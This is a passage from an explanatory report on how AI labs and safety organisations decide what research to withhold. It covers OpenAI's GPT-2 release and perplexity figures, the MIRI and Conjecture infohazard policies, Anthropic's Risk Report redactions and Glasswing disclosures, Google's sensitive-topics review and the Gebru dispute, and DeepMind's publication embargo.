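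The duplicated effort had some lasting benefit. OpenWebText, the dataset the students built because OpenAI's was unavailable, still had close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI also chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly because testers might otherwise appear to risk losing access if they shared unflattering results. There is no sign that this risk affected the partners' findings on GPT-2, but readers had to trust that it had not.

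### Why the case cannot settle the argument

The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 doesn't show whether the fears were unfounded or the precautions worked. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be useful to spammers, or they may have used it without anyone noticing. We can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately in 2019.

The Brown replication is the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Anyone could download a full-size model from late August, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. This is modest evidence that releasing the full model in February would have done little harm. But by August the public had heard six months of warnings about fake text, the students' version was less famous than OpenAI's, and a couple of months is a short time to build a criminal business around a new tool.

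Some researchers dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt, and others argued that the replications had made withholding the model moot. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

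The complaint about fanfare has some substance. The Next Web criticized OpenAI for sending journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI's representatives said they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2, but The Next Web thought the public had probably come away believing that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. OpenAI held back the product but drew a great deal of attention to the idea behind it. That attention was a potential information hazard, because the headlines could have given the idea to spammers who had not thought of using a language model before February 2019.

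OpenAI defended the decision mainly as practice. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research before it built much more powerful systems, and that someone had to create them if none existed. Peter Eckersley of Partnership on AI called the staged release a useful experiment, though OpenAI was a member of his organization. On this view, whether GPT-2 was dangerous matters less than whether laboratories learned how to release dangerous systems.

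*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, notes that some people still recommended staged release. It also gives an example of how staging can fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

Clark himself became more doubtful. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back on "wild-eyed technologists" who had used GPT-2 to make very confident claims about the future. He still thought that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology tend to come true eventually. But in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he concluded that people like him had a poor record of predicting when harms would arrive, how widespread they would be and how severe. He considered this a serious problem for anyone using imagined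 future risks to justify a policy now. A hazard reviewer who recommends a delay relies on this kind of estimate of timing. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, compared with the $50,000 that the Brown students had estimated.

### The Charter and the decisions that followed

The year before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In February 2019 it said that GPT-2 might be an early example of these concerns, which it expected to grow.

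The clause is a prediction about publishing, not a review procedure. It does not specify what triggers a review, who conducts it, or how to tell a safety paper from a risky one. One piece of work can easily be both. For example, OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector to help other researchers study fake text, while conceding that the release would also help adversaries evade detection.

OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 were much more specific than the Charter, and outsiders could argue with them. But they concerned a single model, and an OpenAI researcher today cannot use a list of factors from 2019 to find out which papers need approval or how to appeal a refusal.

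### The dispute over economic research

In 2025, WIRED reported claims by four unnamed people that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm that AI might do to the economy. In a parting message to colleagues, Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's research team, described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

In response, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid difficult subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world also has to take responsibility for the outcomes and work on solutions. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research.

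These accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can hire more economists and study more topics while becoming more selective about which findings it releases. The public evidence is thin, because the four sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot read any paper that OpenAI allegedly withheld.

If the sources are right, this was reputational review. If the team had found, for example, that companies using AI were hiring far fewer junior accountants, no reader could have used that finding to attack anyone, and publishing it anonymously would have removed most of the embarrassment to OpenAI.

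Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include alarming findings that may cause panic or lead to bad laws. But the supposed harm here would come from workers and legislators learning something true about the labor market and acting on it, which is usually a reason to publish. In his memo, as WIRED described it, Kwon made an argument about what people expect from a company in OpenAI's position and did not claim that the research was dangerous. Researchers at Google had made comparable complaints some years earlier.

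The distinction affects who should review a paper. A fraud investigator or a biologist can help a panel judge whether it enables harm, but has no special insight into whether a jobs forecast will annoy customers. Executives have that insight, but they also have a stake in the answer.

### Publishing the perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text they had not seen in training. AI companies usually keep such figures private. The figures cover pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, before developers refine a model for particular tasks.

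Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from roughly 37 percent to 47 percent. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross them only when they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

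Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. This follows the second half of the Charter clause, on sharing safety and standards research. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. He also quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said this was more than Anthropic had done.

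Pachocki mentions a commercial cost but does not discuss whether the figures might themselves increase the danger, for instance by showing rivals how much OpenAI had gained from pretraining and encouraging them to spend more on it. Wasil and colleagues would have the laboratory answer that kind of question before a major release. The risk may well be small, since the essay reveals results but very little about the methods behind them. In 2019 OpenAI did nearly the reverse when it published an account of how GPT-2 worked but withheld the model.

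Outsiders cannot check the new figures the way the Brown students checked GPT-2, because Pachocki measured the models on OpenAI's internal code, which nobody else has. He used that code because the company relied most on those numbers. He acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare because their test data differ, and he hopes the companies can find a common method if they agree to be transparent.

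## MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic: withholding research that could speed up AI

Flu researchers feared that terrorists would misuse their work, and OpenAI had the same concern about spammers. Some AI safety organizations also worry about readers who mean no harm. If a researcher finds a way to train neural networks twice as fast, for example, AI companies will use it to build more powerful systems sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control them.

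The capabilities-acceleration hazard is the risk that a result advances what AI systems can do faster than it advances the means of making them safe. The usual remedies work badly against it. A panel could cut the bank settings from the voice-cloning paper and keep the science, but in a paper on faster training the useful part and the hazardous part are the same. There is also no specific organization to warn, as a bank could be warned about voice cloning. If harm followed years later, it would be hard to trace to one paper.

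Three organizations have described how they handle research that could speed up AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Conjecture is the AI company that Connor Leahy co-founded after his attempt to replicate GPT-2. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI.

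### The argument, premise by premise

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, gave a detailed account of the reasoning when the institute changed its publication policy. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, said he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not offering a proof that others should copy it. His case depends on roughly six premises:

1. AI that is smarter than people could cause a catastrophe, and researchers need time to learn how to prevent one.
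2. Developers can build such AI without first learning how to control it.
3. Research on controlling AI can also help people make it more capable.
4. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which results will do so.
5. Publishing a result brings the more capable systems closer.
6. The safety benefit of publishing now is smaller than the expected harm.

Soares supported the second premise with the example of evolution, which produced intelligent humans without understanding what it was doing. Humans then invented birth control, which works against the reproductive success evolution selected for.

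Soares explained the third with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer instead of a single number. It shows how large an error might be but doesn't make computers any faster, so a safety result of this kind would be fine to share widely. An engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. Soares thought MIRI's work might turn out to be like either one.

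AI research now has some examples of its own. Researchers still argue about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was safety research, since it also has commercial value. In 2023, a Stanford group designed Hyena, a type of neural network meant to process much longer texts with far less computing. The group credited progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and cited work by Anthropic. Hyena supports the third premise, although an acknowledgment in a paper does not show how much longer the designers would have needed without that work.

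The fourth premise, that nobody can know what an idea will lead to in five or ten years, is also a reason to publish, because labs withhold ideas without knowing which ones would have helped a safety researcher somewhere else.

The fifth depends on counterfactual uplift. Soares accepted that the longer MIRI waits, the more likely another group is to find the same result anyway. He also accepted that the argument is weaker if existing methods are already close to producing very powerful AI, because MIRI's insights would then come too late to speed up the work. But his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was very little time.

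Most of the disagreement is about the sixth premise. The standard reply is that safety research suffers when researchers don't share it, and Soares himself listed many of the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and judge their abilities, would get less scientific feedback from outside, and would give donors less information. Safety researchers elsewhere would lose useful ideas. He called these drawbacks substantial and expected MIRI to bear most of them in full.

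He was not very worried that withholding MIRI's research would deprive other researchers, because few of them were using its theories. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which other physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

This is a good reason not to spend months writing papers, but it is weak evidence that the results are hazardous. An idea too obscure to help a safety researcher is probably too obscure to help a company build a better model. Making it clear enough to use increases both the benefit and the hazard. A working theory of alignment also cannot protect anyone until it reaches the companies that build AI, and they might use it to go faster. Soares agreed that MIRI's findings would have to come out eventually.

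### MIRI's default

Under the policy that Soares announced in November 2018, MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the default in the bird-flu case, where reviewers had needed a reason to restrict a paper.

MIRI had checked its work for hazards before. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering.

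The new default postponed this check. Researchers had been worrying about the consequences of an idea before they mentioned it to colleagues, and Soares reported that many of them avoided promising lines of thought as a result. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long process and the support of all present. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there. That is plausible, but it rests on their own impressions, including Soares's, and he did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings.

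Much of the policy was about productivity, because spending less time on writing and not having to defend half-formed ideas would help even a team whose research was harmless.

Soares did not specify who would decide whether to release a finding or how a researcher could challenge a refusal. He allowed for options between secrecy and publication, such as sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups. He also warned that delays might be very long.

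Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organization to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Outsiders have had little chance to collect such data because they can't count the withheld results or judge whether any would have sped up AI.

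MIRI's *2018 in review* (May 2019) still described nondisclosure as the default for its research, but the institute allowed exceptions. For example, one researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI announced that his work would remain public by default. It is unclear whether the policy still applies in 2026.

### Conjecture: secret, private and public

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is much closer to a manual. It covers only hazards related to the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and explicitly excludes public-relations and reputational hazards. One example is leaking code, techniques or theories that make networks train faster. Another is letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in using, a training technique that somebody else has already published. News of Conjecture's interest would be an attention hazard.

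Suppose two Conjecture engineers are studying how a language model stores facts and notice a change that cuts its training time by a third. Either of them can ask for the work to become a secret project. The request goes to Leahy, the infohazard coordinator, who must accept it unless he can show that the matter is too complicated for an immediate yes. Even without a request, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.

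Leahy and the project's leader then discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who needs to. They create an access document that names everyone who knows the secret, including Leahy. The engineers move their notes and code to a folder that only those people can open. From then on they should discuss the work aloud where possible, and keep it out of messages and documents.

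A month later they want a colleague's help. They ask the project leader, then tell everyone on the list and give them a chance to object. Leahy decides if anyone objects. He can also veto adding the colleague when nobody objects, though he is supposed to do so only if he has private information against it. The group may also agree to "whitelist" some facts, for example that the project concerns how models store information, and share those more widely.

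Every member and Leahy must agree before the whole project can move from secret to private. Private information can be shared with a loosely defined group, such as Conjecture's staff or a circle of alignment researchers, but not published in a paper or posted on a forum. Before the project can move from private to public, every member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.

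A single engineer can start this process or block publication of the result. The policy is deliberately biased towards secrecy because publication is hard to reverse. However, a member who has lost interest or is merely nervous can hold up a harmless and useful finding indefinitely, and the policy has no way to overrule them.

Conjecture dismisses anyone who intentionally leaks a secret, including senior leaders, and treats honest mistakes leniently. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional and must share his reasoning with the people who know the secret. If he is the suspect, the next executive in line takes over the case. The line of succession runs from the chief executive to the chief science officer, the chief technology officer and then the research leads, and it also determines who would take over as coordinator.

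Limiting each secret to a short list of people is a sensible response to the leak risk that Wasil and colleagues calculated, but secrecy inside a small company has drawbacks. Ideally, staff who have no need to know are unaware of how many secret projects exist, so two teams could easily end up solving the same problem. The preference for speech over writing makes leaks less likely but leaves a thinner record for anyone who later wants to check whether a decision was right.

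Conjecture planned to discuss the policy with all its staff every quarter. The 2022 text was still on its website in December 2024, but that doesn't establish whether the company follows the policy in 2026 or has ever used it to hold back an important result.

### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Anthropic has far more to withhold than MIRI or Conjecture, because it trains some of the most capable models in the world. In 2023 it divided its research into capabilities work, which it generally does not publish, and two kinds of alignment research, which it generally publishes.

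In an online discussion of this division, a reader asked whether some alignment research should also stay private, and gave human feedback and Hyena as examples. An Anthropic employee replied that the company did not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighed the expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities. Difficult cases went to a formal infohazard review. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish.

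A precise list of worrying topics would point readers towards them, but Anthropic could, without revealing any hazardous idea, explain who sits on the review, whether authors can appeal, and how often it blocks a paper. Conjecture published much of this kind of procedural detail. Anthropic's review remains private, and it is not publicly known whether the company still runs it in the same form in 2026.

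Commercial incentives are another reason to want some outside check. A company that keeps a faster training method to itself slows the method's spread and also keeps an advantage over its competitors. Safety and commercial reasons both favor withholding the method, so even a sincere reviewer at the company would rarely have to choose between them. MIRI sold no AI products, so it had less to gain from secrecy.

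### What Anthropic may cut from a Risk Report

Anthropic has published rules for redacting one kind of document, the Risk Report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company issues a report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify them. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives a non-exhaustive list of reasons for redacting the public version: complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

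Only cuts made for public safety clearly come from a hazard review. Cuts made to protect intellectual property can remove technical details of models and training methods, the kind of information Conjecture treats as hazardous, so a reader might not be able to tell which reason was behind a cut.

Since July, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, contained no such duty, although the company says its previous report already met the new standard. Under the April version, all staff with regular security clearance also received the complete report. Since July, at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in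 a growing company.

The public is therefore better informed about what is missing, but fewer employees can check it. Having fewer checkers is a loss because the policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much. Still, 200 is a large number of people who could object or leak the text.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can each declare a report significantly redacted. Since April the trust has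 also been able to request a review whether or not the two conditions are met.

Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve them. They see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, though it may divide the report's sections among several reviewers. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the redactions were justified and whether any missing passage matters to their disagreements with the report. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size, but are otherwise free to criticize the company.

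Anthropic both defines the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The July update specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The change appears to narrow the circumstances in which outsiders must see an uncut report.

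*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organization GovAI, called the Risk Reports a welcome gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The compulsory review would reduce that reliance, but only if Anthropic judges that the conditions for it apply.

### Sharing what Mythos finds

Anthropic's rules for its model Claude Mythos Preview deal with ordinary misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the unreleased model through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic had at first said it would share the partners' findings itself, which suggested that the partners could not.

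In May the company relaxed this arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that Anthropic began telling partners they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They may share with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. A spokesperson confirmed the change on 18 May and denied that there had ever been a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing. The spokesperson said the partners had asked for confidentiality, which Anthropic then built into their contracts.

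The partners had some reason to ask, since they feared that attackers would target them. But a flaw in one bank's software may also exist at many other banks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing because the programme excluded most of them.

The change affected who may share a finding, but kept the usual delay before publishing technical details. Under the convention described in Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), a researcher publishes a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. By the time of the report, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but the company gave only totals and a few examples, such as a repaired flaw that would have let an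 attacker impersonate a bank's website. It acknowledged that the delay leaves the public with an outdated picture of what AI models can do.

The convention depends on somebody being able to write the patch in time. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the others had probably been reported only recently, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But if a flaw is still open when the 90 days run out, publishing the details could help attackers before users have a patch to install.

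## Google: sensitive-topics review and DeepMind's publication rules

Google employees leaked drafts, emails and internal policy pages that show what the company's reviewers asked authors to change. Most of the known requests concerned Google's image, legal position or competitors, and very few concerned misuse. The leaks make the reasons for Google's changes easier to judge than the reasons for omissions from Anthropic's Risk Reports, where readers cannot always tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or only commercially valuable.

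### The ordinary check and the extra one

Google researchers must get approval for everything they publish, as Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of the company's Ethical AI team, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). The usual check looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets.

In 2020 Google added a second round of review for "sensitive topics". Reuters described the policy from internal web pages and interviews with staff, in a report that also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Three employees said the policy began in June. Google asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public-relations teams before starting work on face analysis, sentiment analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.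 The policy also covered dozens of other topics, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, religion, COVID-19, location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

The review resembles the biologists' old rules in that a list of subjects triggers it and researchers are supposed to ask before the work begins. But the list doesn't pick out hazards very well. A stalker could misuse research on location data, and a police state could misuse face analysis, but it is hard to see who could misuse a paper on insurance. A better guess is that many of the subjects are listed because papers on them could annoy a government, a customer or a regulator.

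According to one of the internal pages, the reason was that projects that look inoffensive increasingly raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Ethical issues could include misuse, but the three teams that researchers had to consult specialize in the other kinds of issues.

### What reviewers changed

Reuters found at least three papers in which reviewers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

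The first was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see next on services like YouTube. A senior manager who read it shortly before publication told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had listed concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, produce discriminatory results and increase political polarization. According to the published version, the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products. The published paper did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

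The second paper used Google Translate to study how AI could understand a foreign language. According to one source, the authors softened a passage about the product's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to.

The third, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, is the most interesting because it had a dual use. It showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. People who build models need to know this, but it also helps anyone who wants to extract private details from one. A hazard reviewer would have asked how much the paper helped such a person, and whether the authors had warned the companies whose models were vulnerable.

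The known edits addressed neither question. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, described them in a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues, according to *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021). Company lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers also had them delete references to Google technology, the finding about copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive". Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious".

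Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms that the authors had used inaccurately. This is plausible for "breach", which has a legal meaning, but much less so for "concerns". Reviewers and authors exchanged more than 100 emails about this paper, but the reviewers seem to have focused on legal exposure and tone.

Three papers are a small share of the company's output. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. The three cases became public because somebody complained or leaked information, so we can't infer from them how often reviewers asked for such changes.

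### The Gebru paper: two accounts

The best-documented refusal concerns *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models that Gebru wrote with colleagues at Google and outside researchers, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Google used such a model in its search engine. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft covered four risks of ever larger models: their energy use and cost, training data too vast for anyone to check, research effort diverted from better approaches, and fluent text that fools people.

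Gebru's side gave its account in a letter from the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change. Citing the letter, VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reports that a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, first approved the paper in September 2020. Nearly 30 colleagues assessed it before it entered PubApprove, the company's approval system. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that the paper was submitted for internal review on 7 October and approved the next day. Gebru says that she told the public-relations and policy teams about the project before writing anything, and that in two months they sent her no comments, only requests for updates.

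In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Gebru recalls hearing that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. She had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to comply.

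Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full, next to an email from Gebru. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it was approved and submitted before reviewers could respond. He said a team from several departments then reviewed it "as part of our regular process", decided it did not meet the company's standard, and told the authors why.

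Both accounts say that the paper was approved in about a day and that the decisive review came after the authors had submitted it. Gebru's side treated the approval as the company's decision, while Dean considered it a shortcut. If the two weeks were a firm requirement, the system should not have let a paper through without them. An organization can reasonably let senior people overrule a manager's approval, but authors need to know beforehand that the approval is provisional.

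It is not known whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics round.

### The reasons and the appeal

Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru without sending her a copy, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document proposed no specific edits. It said the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and it claimed that all of Google's uses of large language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems in the paper.

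Dean gave more scholarly reasons in his email to staff. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later research on more efficient ones, and discussed bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it. At a staff meeting in February, he went further and said it was a problem to cite figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better ones.

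An error of that size would matter in any paper. Gebru defended the citation, noting that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to make models smaller or measure their bias but argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender said she was very open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review".

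Even if Dean was right about the science, his objections called for a revision. The staff letter says the final version was not due for more than a month, which would have been plenty of time to correct a figure and add some references. Google demanded a retraction instead and gave the authors no chance to revise.

On the Monday after Thanksgiving, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that the paper would be either withdrawn or stripped of its Google affiliations. Google was apparently willing to let the same text circulate without Google's name on it, so preventing misuse cannot have been the aim. The executives may mainly have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may have sincerely thought the work was poor, since a company might remove its name for either reason. The remark about Google's own products suggests that they wanted to avoid embarrassment, but the only public record of it comes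 from Gebru.

Gebru did not have the objections in writing, did not know who had made them and could not talk to those people. She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", that asked how the authors might revise the paper. She sent it to Kacholia, but by her account Google ignored it.

On 1 December she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team for her departure. The same day she emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, then the company's main AI laboratory. She complained of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference.

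Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the second email that she said were unfit for a Google manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

Google had some reason to keep its reviewers anonymous, as journals do, because referees speak more freely when the author does not know who they are. But a journal normally sends the author the referees' comments, and an editor who did not write them considers the reply. At Google, Dean and Kacholia made the final decision on the paper, and Kacholia also received the appeal and dismissed the person who had brought it. Google kept a record of its objections but treated it as privileged and confidential, so it was of little use to the authors.

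Despite the refusal, a version of the paper appeared online in January 2021 without any Google affiliation. Google could put pressure on its own employees, but Bender had tenure at a university. The paper listed a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors, because Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of the Ethical AI team, had removed her name on the company's orders. Before it appeared, the draft had circulated among AI researchers, many of whom found it unremarkable, according to Simonite. The paper would probably have attracted far less attention without the dispute.

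Google fired Mitchell in February for moving confidential files out of the company. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

### Google's promised repairs

Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. In a memo that month, Dean conceded that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", according to *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*, a CNN report carried by SouthGATV. He told staff at the February meeting that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

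The main change was a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and guide researchers through the reviews. Google was already trying it out and planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June 2021. The research unit's chief operating officer expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Ghahramani said the company had to accept the discomfort of research that criticized it.

A questionnaire would have made it easier to predict which papers would trigger a review, and it might have spared harmless papers a long one. It would not have helped Gebru much, because her complaint was about what happened after somebody objected. None of the changes that Dastin and Dave describe gave authors a right to see objections in writing or to appeal to someone who had not made the decision.

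### DeepMind's embargo

In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. DeepMind was famous for publishing important results, such as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged laboratory had made publishing considerably harder. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

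*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the report: under the new rules, papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication, and researchers needed approval from several people. Some papers were never published. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers containing sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and papers in which Gemini compared badly with competitors. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid looking "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that these systems included OpenAI's models.

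DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a great deal of research. It replied that it published work on security flaws under a responsible disclosure policy, according to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post about the newspaper's report.

Three motives are mixed together here, though the embargo looks mostly competitive. A researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the Transformer paper" today, a remark that Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats. The transformer is the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI then used for its GPT models. Publishing it helped Google's rivals enormously and also sped up AI in general, which is the harm that MIRI and Conjecture wanted to prevent by withholding research. An embargo would slow both effects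 equally, so the motive can't be inferred from the rule alone. The scientists said that the purpose was to protect the company's lead, which is some evidence that the motive was competitive.

Blocking a paper in which Gemini performs worse than a competitor is a clearer case of protecting a product's reputation. Such a paper need not reveal any method and would not help an attacker. OpenAI's alleged reluctance to publish unwelcome economic research would serve the same purpose.

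Publishing research on flaws in a competitor's chatbot could be hazardous, because readers might exploit the flaws before the owner has fixed them. DeepMind's disclosure policy would be the right way to handle that risk, but it calls for a delay, and the scientists described refusals. The stated reason, that publication might look hostile, concerns relations between two companies. DeepMind and the scientists may also have had different papers in mind, since DeepMind could publish most of its security findings and still have blocked a few for diplomatic reasons.

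This evidence is weaker than what Reuters had for the events of 2020. The scientists spoke anonymously, and no leaked draft shows what a reviewer objected to in a particular paper. The scientists may also be unusually dissatisfied, since some had quit because of the rules. But seven is a fair number of sources, and DeepMind disputed only part of what they said.

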